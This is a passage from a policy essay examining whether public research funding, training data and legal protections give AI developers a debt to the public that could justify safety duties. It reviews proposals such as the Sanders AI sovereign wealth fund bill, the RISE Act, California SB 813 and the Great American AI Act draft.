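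Mazzucato wants the state to take a share of the gains from innovation, for example through equity, royalties or loans that successful firms repay at a higher rate. Some of her other proposals would limit prices or require firms to reinvest profits. These measures would share the gains more widely, but they are not safety rules.

Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University, comes closer to an argument for safety. In an October 2024 Project Syndicate essay, written shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, she wrote that private firms regularly "get a free ride" on publicly paid scientists, then use patents and trade secrecy to keep others out. DeepMind made AlphaFold's code public but holds patents on the system, and she objected that this gives the company the final say over its use. She asked why governments hand over years of publicly funded research without making sure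 that the public has a say in how companies use it, and gave SB 1047's shutdown requirement as an example of what the public had lost.

Even Pistor's argument needs a second premise. Public funding might entitle people to a say in how companies use AI, but it doesn't explain why they should demand a shutdown switch instead of lower prices. She gives a reason based on danger when she compares AI companies' arguments with those of oil companies that denied the risk of climate change. She also overstates how new corporate science is. She calls the 2024 chemistry prize the first Nobel in a natural science for a multinational's employees, but two IBM researchers shared the physics prize in 1986.

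The Italian writer Alberto Mingardi criticised Mazzucato in 2015 for treating accidental results as if governments had planned them. Officials who funded the early internet wanted a research network, and private firms later found uses that nobody in government had foreseen. This weakens the picture of the state as a far-sighted investor, but taxpayers still paid for the network.

Another criticism is that Mazzucato's examples are selective. *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) notes that NSF funding helped to produce PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, while other public money went to Solyndra and to a failed nuclear-powered aircraft. To avoid choosing examples, the paper studies American patents from 1950 to 2015. Publicly funded, privately owned patents made up about 2% of the total but accounted for roughly 20% of medium-term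 swings in productivity growth. Start-ups were more strongly linked to later growth than established companies, but only when they had public money.

*Where Do Technology Shocks Come From?* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, July 2026) estimates that the social return to public research is about twice the return to private research. This supports Mazzucato on the value of public research but complicates her complaint about the rewards. A social return includes what workers, customers and other firms gain, so a high one means that the patent owners did not keep all the gains. The estimate depends on an economic model, and the team can't rule out every other cause of the link between patents and growth.

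### What legal protection is worth

A company's legal protections can be worth more than its grants, but most of them are available to every firm.

| Protection | What a frontier developer gains | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Its investors don't pay for damage beyond the company's assets | All incorporated firms |
| Trade secrecy | It can sue people who steal its model weights or training methods | All firms |
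| Permissive copyright rules | It can train on some works without buying licences | Anyone who copies for a permitted purpose, though AI developers copy the most |
| Export controls on chips | Chinese rivals have less computing power | Mainly AI and cloud companies outside China |
| Government help against theft and copying | It gets warnings and intelligence that it couldn't buy | Mainly the leading AI developers, where the help is specific to AI |

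Limited liability protects the shareholders of any corporation, but it is worth more when the company could do enormous damage. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The company couldn't pay for $90 billion of the damage and its shareholders wouldn't have to, so each release shifts $90 million of expected loss onto the victims. A florist's shareholders have the same protection but almost never need it. Any argument that this special benefit creates a special duty depends on the argument from risk, because the size of the benefit can only be calculated from the danger of the model.

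Trade secret protection has no time limit, and the same law protects a soft-drink maker's recipe. It is very valuable to frontier developers because model weights may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce but take only minutes to copy.

Copyright rules are harder to classify. Since 2019, European law has let people copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis unless the owner objects. American developers rely on fair use, and the courts are still deciding how it applies. The European rule also helps others, such as a cancer researcher who searches a million papers by computer, but the saving on licences grows with the amount copied. At $300 a book, a tenth of what Anthropic paid per title to settle its piracy case, licences for a million books would cost $300 million.

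Export controls favour a much smaller group, American developers, because some of their rivals can't buy the best hardware. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Chip makers bear much of the cost; for example, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the government restricted a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The controls can also burden developers. A rule issued in January 2025 would have covered exports of the most advanced model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

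Officials justify these controls on national security grounds, so the help to developers is mostly a side effect. Some companies want this help, and Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter chip controls. That makes it a willing recipient in Simmons's sense, whereas a developer that opposed the controls would merely have received the benefit.

Help against theft is the clearest favour to frontier developers. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that security agencies work with leading American developers to protect their systems from hackers and disloyal employees. Developers also want help against distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a more expensive model's answers. Novelists whose books a developer copied might find it odd that the developer wants the state to stop others from copying its models' answers.

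The state could in principle offer help protecting model weights from theft only to companies that accept safety audits. The threat to withhold it from a company that refused would be hard to believe, though, because a stolen model might help criminals or a hostile government attack the public.

### Who could collect the debt

Hinton studied at Cambridge and Edinburgh, worked at universities in San Diego and Pittsburgh, and spent most of his later career in Toronto, with about three years in London, as CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton* describes. If his work created a debt, taxpayers in the UK, the US and Canada could claim part of it, and so could several charities. AlphaFold adds more possible claimants, because DeepMind published its predictions with a research organisation funded by more than 20 countries.

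Canadians have argued for years about who benefits from the country's public research. Louis Têtu, who ran the software company Coveo, told Hemmadi in 2022 that too much of the return was going to foreign firms. Garth Gibson, then head of Toronto's AI institute, replied that Canadian companies hadn't known what to do with the discoveries, while foreign ones had. The AI scientist Richard Sutton pointed to the jobs and tax revenue from DeepMind's Edmonton laboratory, which Google closed in 2023.

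Reciprocity is an awkward justification for the existing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, because most of the research grants came from the US, Canadian and British governments. The states' residents pay federal taxes, and California can also cite its public universities, but neither fact entitles a state to claim everything developers owe in return for public funding. Under the risk argument, a state needs only to show that its residents are in danger.

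The age of the spending is less of a problem, since a government can collect on a 30-year-old loan even though many of the original taxpayers have died. But a loan has terms, and most grants for basic research put no conditions on people who later read the results. In 1979, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the American nuclear submarine programme, objected to private ownership of publicly funded inventions. Abdulla and Corrigan quote him saying such inventions should be available "for any citizen to use or not as he sees fit". Under that principle, an AI company may also use public research without owing anything for it.

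Congress rejected Rickover's view in the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and companies own the patents on inventions they make with federal money. The government can still "march in" and force the owner to license an invention in certain circumstances, such as an unmet health need, but as of August 2023 it had never done so. This power would have little effect on AI. *The Feasibility of Using Bayh-Dole March-In Rights to Lower Drug Prices* (Ouellette and Sampat, 2024) explains that march-in rights apply only to patents from federally funded research. A developer doesn't need a licence to use unpatented methods from a published paper.

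### How to measure the special benefit

To estimate the debt, a researcher would have to start with what frontier developers received, then subtract what any comparable firm gets and what the developers paid in return, such as salaries for publicly trained scientists. Some of the necessary records exist. For example, American accounting rules require state and local governments to report the revenue they give up through tax abatements, though not always company by company.

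Records of research funding are less reliable. A 2024 study in *Science* found that 28% of patents from federally funded research failed to disclose the funding, a figure unrelated to Fleming's similar one. IPWatchdog's *Claims That Scientists are Underreporting Federal Support on Patents* (2024) disputes the finding because a paper and a related patent may not describe the same work. Any duty that depends on public funding would face this difficulty in tracing it. Durvasula, Ouellette and Williams make the same point in *Private and Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2021) about proposals to cut the prices of drugs developed with public support.

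Even perfect records wouldn't show what would have happened without the grants. The University of Toronto's *'It all starts with discovery research,' federal science minister says* suggests that without public funding for Hinton, the breakthrough might have happened elsewhere or not at all. These possibilities imply very different debts. If another laboratory would have made the same discovery two years later, public funding gave developers a two-year head start.

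Arora and colleagues' 2023 study used changes in federal research budgets that depended on which politicians sat on congressional committees, because those changes had little to do with how promising the science was. Researchers could use similar changes to compare areas of AI that gained money with areas that lost it, and estimate how much sooner companies produced useful results where funding rose.

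The best evidence of what limited liability is worth to a developer would be the price insurers would charge to cover damage beyond the developer's own assets. Regulators could ask insurers for quotes. If insurers refused to offer cover at any price, that would be useful evidence about the danger.

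## Whether the debt would be owed in safety or in money

Even if researchers could put a figure on what frontier developers owe the public, that figure wouldn't determine whether developers should pay in cash or shares or spend the same amount on making their models safer. Nearly all the prominent proposals based on what developers received would have them pay in cash or shares. Furendal wants compensation for the commons, and Mazzucato wants the state to share in the profits from research it paid for. The computer scientist Vincent argues that shared data justifies a tax that would fund dividends. RadicalxChange (2026) describes a plan to pay people part of the profits from the models their data helped to train, and to treat each model as a kind of company in which they hold shares.

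Actual settlements have also been made in money or shares. In 2025 an American judge approved a settlement with Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that had collected people's photographs from the web without asking. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, the settlement gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company. The Trump administration similarly demanded 10% of the chip maker Intel in place of a grant that the Biden administration had promised. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thought this a better return for taxpayers than "just giving grants away".

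### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Its first finding states the reciprocity premise: "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." The findings also trace AI's economic value to "humanity's collective intelligence" and accuse a few oligarchs of having "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders compares this resource with oil. Norway and Alaska put oil revenue into public funds, and Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

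Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The American government doesn't own the books and web pages that developers copied. Sanders could answer that they belong to the public, but then he would need an argument like Furendal's that individual authors' work forms a common inheritance.

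The bill would make each company issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of all the company's shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would halve every existing owner's percentage stake. The company would pay this tax once, but would owe the Treasury matching shares whenever it issued more.

The tax would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. That includes companies that run AI data centres, make computing hardware for them, build advanced robots, or develop, distribute or sell a model trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company that mixed AI with other business would have 90 days to separate the two.

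The debt serves as a reason to tax the AI industry, but it doesn't determine which companies would pay or how much. A firm that rents out data centres would give up half its shares even if it had copied no one's work, while a developer that had trained on the whole web but sold only $150 million worth of AI a year would pay nothing. The rate would be 50% however much a company had copied.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. With the Senate's consent, the president would appoint its seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would cast all the votes attached to the shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. It would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

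Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, after costs, on direct payments to the public and on services such as health care and education. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that this would start at more than $1,000 a person:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people

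The cash for these payments might be hard to find. The bill would not require the fund to sell any shares to pay the public. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would together have to distribute $700 billion a year to cover the payments from dividends alone. Chip makers could afford part of that, but developers that lose money rarely pay dividends.

Sanders' bill would not require a company to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an incident. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sanders himself doesn't expect the bill to pass, and that David Sacks called it "straight up confiscation of property".

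### Voluntary stakes, taxes and windfall promises

Sam Altman's idea of a 5% stake for the public, which Moon reported in July, is much milder. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then in early talks about it, and that Altman had argued that a financial stake was the best way to share the gains from AI. Vice President JD Vance had already indicated that the White House would support owning shares in AI companies. But income from the government's existing shareholdings goes to the government without being set aside for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2026), so a stake would not by itself pay for anything that made AI safer.

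According to The Next Web, Sanders met Altman before introducing the bill and dismissed a voluntary offer of "5 per cent of our profits" as buying off the public. While a company is losing money, a share of its profits is worth less than the same share of its stock, because the profit share pays nothing until the company makes a profit.

Sarah Polcz and Jeremy Bearer-Friend, the law professors whose work Sanders drew on, want a compulsory tax. In August 2026, they argued in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that this was the best way to secure the public's position as a co-owner. Avi-Yonah (2026) adds that a tax passed by Congress would be more transparent and would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

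In their original law review article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz justify the tax by pointing to four problems: the unauthorised use of people's work, job losses, discrimination by AI systems and the concentration of wealth. Only the first involves something developers received. Bearer-Friend told GW Today, in *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?*, that taking the public's data "in itself entitles us to co-ownership". The other three are harms, which would support the tax even if developers had paid for all the work they used.

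The professors leave the rate to politicians but don't want the state to have a controlling stake, so Sanders's 50% is at or beyond the limit of what they proposed. They also discuss who should hold the shares. Distributing them directly to the public would compensate people more visibly but give the public less control over AI, because millions of small shareholders rarely influence a company. A public fund would have more say over how the company behaved.

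Proposals to share AI's profits are older than the dispute over training data. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these ever became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. That would now be over $1 trillion a year, more than any company has ever earned. O'Keefe and his colleagues argued that advanced AI should benefit everyone, and they thought companies might agree because a promise about such an unlikely event costs little today. They were not trying to collect a debt. A company that signed would owe money once it became enormously rich, but it would not have to do any safety work before then.

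### What the polls asked

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that most Americans support the stock transfer. The polling company questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, the day Sanders introduced his bill and the day after. It asked whether they supported or opposed a senator's proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and it named Sanders to a randomly chosen half of them.

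Support was 69% among the 849 people whose question didn't name Sanders and 64% among the 841 whose question did. With samples of this size, a gap of five points could be chance. The gap between parties was larger. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported the proposal when the senator was unnamed, and that Republican support was 48% when the question named Sanders.

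Respondents had to pick a degree of support or opposition, with no option for people who weren't sure, and the question mentioned no drawbacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists wording among the reasons to be careful with the result. In another Verasight poll, published on 13 July, 1,000 adults could tick any of seven policies they would ask for on AI. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay for a dividend, but only 39.9% chose it (Verasight, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). The two questions describe different policies, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

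The June question also included no reason for the transfer. Supporters may have believed that companies owed the public for its data, or they may have wanted money, feared for their jobs or disliked billionaires. The poll is therefore weak evidence that people accept the reciprocity argument.

Safety rules were more popular than shares in the same June survey, so a politician who wants safety rules doesn't have to win people over with a dividend first. Among respondents, 89% wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% wanted independent reviews before deployment, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block a system that posed a risk.

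### From benefits to safety duties

Pistor comes closest to arguing that publicly funded research alone justifies safety duties, but she also relies on the danger of AI, as Huang and Siddarth do when they propose audits. Less prominent writers may have made that argument, but it has not shaped any of the main proposals.

Someone could try to argue from a benefit to a safety obligation in at least four ways, and they support different duties.

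| What the developer would owe | Data disclosure | Safety plans | Testing | Incident reports | Delaying a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience to the rules other participants follow | Partly | If developers share a rule | If developers share a rule | Partly | If developers share a rule |
| Information in return for information | Yes | If the company already has one | No | Partly | No |
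| Care, because the public bears the losses | Rarely | Yes, given danger | Yes, given danger | Yes, given danger | Yes, given danger |
| Shares that carry votes | If the owners ask | If the owners ask | If the owners ask | If the owners ask | If the owners can block it |

### Following the rules that other participants follow

In a shared effort, doing one's part usually means doing what everyone else does. So a developer that benefits from Wikipedia, published science and open-source software could owe what editors, scientists and programmers ask of one another.

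Some of these customs resemble the duties in frontier AI laws. Wikipedia's licence requires credit, and a developer can't give credit without disclosing its sources. Scientists describe their methods so that others can check their results, and a developer that publishes test scores has the same reason to explain how it got them. Programmers who find a security flaw in shared software customarily tell its maintainers and give them time to fix the flaw before publishing the details. A developer whose agents found such a flaw would owe the same warning, which is a limited kind of incident report.

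Programmers' customs also count against a duty to test. Open-source licences usually offer the code "as is", with no promise that it works or does no damage. A developer that treated the public as most programmers treat their users could release an untested model with a disclaimer. A frontier model can do far more damage than ordinary software, but that is the risk argument, and it would apply whether or not the developer had used any open-source code.

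Fair play would require developers to write safety plans, run tests and delay releases only if they had a common rule about doing so, such as an agreement to finish certain tests before each release. A critic who wanted them to adopt such a rule would have to explain what the tests were for, and would again have to appeal to danger.

The obligation to follow the custom of reporting flaws depends least on the risk argument. Programmers adopted the custom because unfixed flaws are dangerous, but a developer can be obliged to follow it simply because it takes part and relies on others to do the same. A company that only downloads finished software, and never reports flaws or benefits from others' private warnings, could argue that it doesn't take part.

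### Information in return for information

The most natural argument for data disclosure is that developers took information, so perhaps they owe information in return. A novelist can't tell whether a company trained on her book unless the company discloses it, and she needs to know before she can object or ask for payment. California's AB 2013 requires a general summary of training data, although its defenders justify it by what users need to know.

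It is hard to derive a duty to publish safety plans and test results from a debt to the people who wrote the training text, because they weren't writing reports on what the model could do. A defender could make the debt more general by arguing that developers learned from scientists who published their findings openly, so they should publish their own findings, including those about dangers.

That would be a reason to publish existing safety plans and test results, but not to run any tests. A company that never looked for dangerous capabilities would have nothing to disclose, and if each test created more to publish, a secretive company might prefer to run fewer. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the tests, but it would need a separate reason to do so.

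A general duty of openness would also conflict with some safety rules. A developer that had benefited from open publication could reciprocate most fully by releasing its model weights, and one of the four requests in CC signals is for developers to keep their systems open. SB 53, by contrast, makes large developers explain how they protect their weights from theft. Openness would also favour publishing every detail of an incident, including attack methods that others could copy, whereas in California developers report incidents to the state in confidence. Anyone who wants companies to publish their safety plans but guard their weights has to sort information by how dangerous it is. The debt gives no basis for that distinction, because the developer took both kinds of information from the same public sources.

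### Care in return for carrying the loss

An insurer that covers a warehouse against fire can insist on sprinklers. Limited liability puts the public in a similar position, because the public bears any damage that a developer can't pay for. It could reasonably demand care in return.

In the earlier example of a model that might cause a $100 billion disaster, each release left the public with an expected loss of $90 million. The $20 million of testing and safeguards would halve that loss, so the public would come out $25 million ahead even if it paid for them itself. An insurer in the public's position would demand them.

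This argument supports nearly every duty in the frontier laws. A fire insurer wants to see a safety plan, have the building inspected, hear about small fires and sometimes keep the building closed until the wiring is fixed. The argument gives less support to data disclosure, except where the training material is itself hazardous, such as detailed work on making viruses more infectious.

This argument relies on the risk argument more than any of the others does, because the benefit is the danger itself. Anyone who can estimate the $90 million can already justify the precautions without mentioning a benefit.

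Reciprocity still offers a reply to shareholders who ask why their company should pay, which is that they gain from an arrangement that leaves other people exposed. But this reply would lose its force if the company bought insurance for all the damage it could cause. Nobody would be left with an unpaid bill, but the company could still kill people, and the case for testing its models would be nearly as strong as before.

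The comparison also fails because an insurer can refuse to cover the warehouse, while people who might suffer from an AI accident can't refuse the risk. They can't bargain as an insurer does, so they need a legislature to impose the terms for them.

Paying the public in shares would do little to solve this problem. If an AI company caused a disaster that bankrupted it, the public's half of the company would become worthless just as the victims needed compensation. The Sanders bill would bar the fund from rescuing failing AI companies. That would protect the fund from one kind of loss but wouldn't help anyone the companies had injured.

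### A vote in return for shares

Sanders links the debt to safety through the commission's votes, which his office describes as giving Americans "the ability to slow it down". Bearer-Friend and Polcz make a similar case for public ownership, because they think owners get information directly and can act before harm occurs. They accept that a public voice on boards might delay some development.

A vote could support any of the five duties, because a board can order tests or delay a release for any lawful reason. The bill would make this easier by protecting the fund's directors from liability when they put public safety ahead of profit. Ordinary directors who do that worry about shareholder lawsuits.

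But a vote gives the public power over the company without imposing a duty on it. SB 53 requires incident reports no matter who governs California, while a commission that lost interest in safety could stop asking for them. Public safety would be one of the commission's five unranked goals, and only one of its seven seats would go to a representative of public safety or national security. The commission's reports on its work inside companies would also leave out confidential business information, so the public might never see the test results its directors had seen.

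The public's influence would also depend on the size of its stake. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but couldn't pass one without help from other shareholders, so it could stop a merger more easily than it could start a testing programme. Boards also don't usually vote on each new model, so the fund's directors would first have to persuade at least one other director to bring releases before the board. A 5% stake like the one Altman suggested would give the public a right to raise objections at annual meetings but hardly any power to stop a launch.

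Of the four arguments, this one depends least on danger to justify the public's power. Wilkins and Tucker defend public shareholdings as a way to give people a say in how a few companies change work and public debate, and that reason would hold even if AI were perfectly safe. Risk becomes relevant when someone has to decide how to vote. In his article, Sanders mentions a fear that AI could come to act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". Without that fear, a commission concerned with public finances would have good reason to vote for a quick and profitable release.

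One clause of the bill would make the vote much weaker as a safety measure, because it would bar the commission from using its votes in competing AI companies to coordinate how they compete, or in ways that have that effect. The rule is reasonable, since a shareholder with half of every developer could otherwise fix prices across the industry. But developers also compete on release dates. If the commission voted to hold back new models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until all three had passed the same tests, the companies could argue that it had broken the rule. If it delayed only one of them, the others would gain customers while they kept selling their own untested models.

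## Proposals that exchange public benefits for safety duties

Some American officials and lawmakers have offered developers something they want in return for disclosure, testing or audits. These proposals come closest to putting the bargain argument into practice. The Sanders bill, by contrast, would take half of each AI company's shares and require no safety work.

| Proposal | What the developer gets | What it must do | If it fails | Status in early December 2026 |
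|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (2025) | Immunity from some lawsuits when professionals use its product | Publish a model card and the model's instructions, and keep them current | It can lose the immunity | Not enacted |
| California SB 813 (2025) | A presumption in court that it took reasonable care | Earn a certificate from an approved private body | It loses the presumption | Stalled in 2025 |
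| Federal-sites order (January 2025) | Federal land for a data centre | Guard against theft and let the government test its models | The lease would decide | Repealed in July 2025 |
| White House recommendations (March 2026) | Freedom from state laws on AI development | Nothing specific to frontier safety | Nothing | Advice to Congress |
| Voluntary access framework (June 2026) | Nothing guaranteed | Show the government new models before release, if it agrees to | No stated penalty | In operation |
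| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Three years without state laws on model development | Publish safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors | Up to $1m per violation per day | Never introduced as a bill |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | One national set of frontier safety rules, and limits on emergency bans | Much the same, with duties that grow with the company | Up to $1m per violation per day, or $10m for defying an emergency order | In committee |

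### Immunity when professionals use the product

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would bar lawsuits against a developer over errors its product made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the product. The first is a model card, which describes the training data sources, test methods, performance, limitations and safeguards. The second is the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including the hidden text the model receives before a user's question, any written constitution used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer could redact trade secrets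 only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to warn professionals about known ways the product fails.

This is a lot of information, and none of the three state frontier laws requires developers to publish a model's instructions. A company could decline the immunity, so it would have a weaker complaint about revealing its data sources than xAI has against California.

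Patients and clients would bear the losses from this exchange. The bill defines an error to include misleading output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and developers lose immunity only for recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill would therefore mostly block claims of ordinary carelessness. Suppose a scanning tool misses a tumour because of a fault that its developer should have caught, and the patient loses $2 million in earnings and medical costs. If her radiologist used the tool carefully, she has no claim against him, and the bill would block her claim against the developer, so she would bear the whole loss.

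The penalty for breaking the terms is also light. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for harm that the missing update caused.

The bill has little to do with catastrophic risk. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is not a professional serving a client, so the immunity wouldn't apply, and the bill's conditions don't require developers to test for that danger. The exchange would be fair to patients only if the published documents prevented more errors than the threat of lawsuits does, and the bill provides no way to measure this. Congress had not enacted the bill by its intended start date of 1 December 2025.

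### Certification as a defence in court

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let AI developers choose to have their models certified as meeting safety standards. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify the models and to set the standards for reducing risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the person harmed would have had to prove otherwise.

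The presumption is a smaller concession than the RISE Act's immunity because a victim could still win. It still matters because most of the evidence about how a developer tested its model is inside the company, and the victim would have to find it. Cunningham's safe-harbour bill in Illinois would give developers more in return for less, offering immunity from most claims over critical harms if they publish two documents.

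The fairness of SB 813's exchange depended on the certifiers. Developers could have chosen among approved organisations and would have had a reason to pick the most lenient. The attorney general could have withdrawn an organisation's approval, but only after noticing that its standards were too low, and by then a certified model might already have hurt someone. The bill stalled in the state senate in May 2025. That September, California's legislators passed SB 53, which had no similar protection for developers.

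### Federal land for data centres

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites for very large AI data centres. Companies would lease the land and get help with permits and grid connections. In return, they would pay all construction costs, supply enough new clean power to match their use, protect their facilities and models from theft, and cooperate with government tests of whether models developed there threatened national security.

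This was probably the fairest exchange of the group. The government would have kept the land, and nobody would have lost a right to sue. The conditions were also closely related to the benefit, because a government that hosts the training of a powerful model has an interest in knowing what the model can do and keeping it from being stolen.

But the conditions applied only to companies that wanted the land. A week after Biden signed the order, OpenAI and its partners announced their Stargate project, whose first data centre was already under construction on private land in Texas. On 23 July 2025, before anyone had built a data centre under Biden's order, President Trump revoked it. His replacement order still offered data-centre builders federal land and faster permits but no longer required them to have models tested.

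### Two White House measures in 2026

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a national AI law overriding state laws on AI development. It also proposed protections in other areas, such as child safety, but did not ask Congress to make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks, publish safety plans or report incidents. Developers would no longer have had to follow state safety laws, and would have taken on no frontier safety duties in return.

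Congress had already rejected a similar offer. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That pause also included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

The White House changed its approach after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities beyond those of earlier systems, in April. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for developers to show new models to the government before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the government can have access for up to 30 days, and the order says that it creates no licensing requirement. *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, describes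 a programme led by the National Security Agency that evaluates how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

This framework places obligations on developers that join but promises them no fixed benefit. Joining is voluntary, but developers' main reason to join may be fear of how the government would respond if they refused. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, and in practice the company had to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

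The public can't easily judge whether the arrangement is worthwhile. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials would not disclose how it works. A future president could also cancel it in a day, as Trump cancelled Biden's order on federal sites.

### The Great American AI Act

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for comment before formal introduction (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). For three years, the draft would bar states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

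In return, the federal government would take over most of what the state frontier laws do. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish and follow a safety framework. Any developer with a frontier model and more than $50 million in revenue would publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days.

The audits would go further than the state laws. Every six months, an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, would review each large developer. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework and whether that framework was good enough. The draft would put something close to the risk argument into law by judging the framework on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the probability and size of each.

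Developers would have received the benefit, a freeze on state laws, before most of their duties began. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, the freeze would have started that day, but safety frameworks and audits would not have been due until 1 January 2028. All these provisions would have expired on 1 January 2030, so developers would have had three years of freedom from state laws in return for two years of audits. In the first year, California could not have enforced its requirement to publish and follow a safety framework, and no federal requirement would have replaced it. The federal system for receiving incident reports could have taken up to 180 days to set up.

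A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A month-long violation could cost up to $30 million, or 0.15% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Bullock points out that a developer could be punished for failing to hire an auditor or for denying the auditor access to records, but might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations.

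Two less prominent clauses also favour the industry. People harmed in a catastrophe could still sue the developer, but could sue its auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence. This would make auditing less risky, but would also remove one of an auditor's main reasons to be thorough. The other clause would stop any government from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gives the federal centre. If courts applied that clause to audit material, it could defeat the purpose of the audits.

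### Bullock's objection and the sponsors' defence

Bullock calls the draft the best publicly introduced federal framework for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He likes its federal oversight because the federal government has far more money and expertise than any state. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which California can't do under SB 53. He says xAI satisfies that law with a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and generally. Because companies pay their own auditors under the Illinois law, he also expects those auditors to compete by being lenient unless someone supervises them.

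He would accept federal rules that replaced only the state laws on the same subjects, but he thinks courts would interpret the freeze more broadly. Courts tend to judge a law by what it does, whatever it claims to regulate. When California banned the sale of certain pork, for example, the Supreme Court treated the ban as an attempt to regulate slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow. By that reasoning, the freeze would block a state law if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model.

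Bullock expects the freeze to block a Colorado law, California's AB 2013, and part of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. It might also affect state laws on chatbots used by children. He worries most about laws that states have not yet written. States have passed AI safety laws much more easily than Congress has, and the freeze would cover 2027 to 2029, when he expects the risks to grow and become harder to deny.

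The sponsors argue that the state rules would survive in a better form. A document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), calls the state frontier laws "federalized" and says national officials can better implement the laws' standards. State attorneys general could still enforce those standards. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the sponsors also called their draft the start of a national conversation and argued that rules for such a powerful technology will last only if both parties write them.

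This is a reasonable defence of replacing SB 53 and its counterparts, but it doesn't cover everything the draft would block. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt AB 2013. The federal reports that developers would publish for each model need not describe the training data. The public would therefore lose the one state disclosure rule that deals directly with the data developers took, in exchange for safety duties.

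The exchange was also mostly between politicians. Bullock describes it as a compromise in which Obernolte accepted real duties on developers and Trahan accepted the freeze. Unlike under the RISE Act, developers couldn't avoid the duties by turning down the benefit. Congress would impose the duties because of the danger, and would include the freeze to win enough votes to pass them.

### The FRONTIER Act

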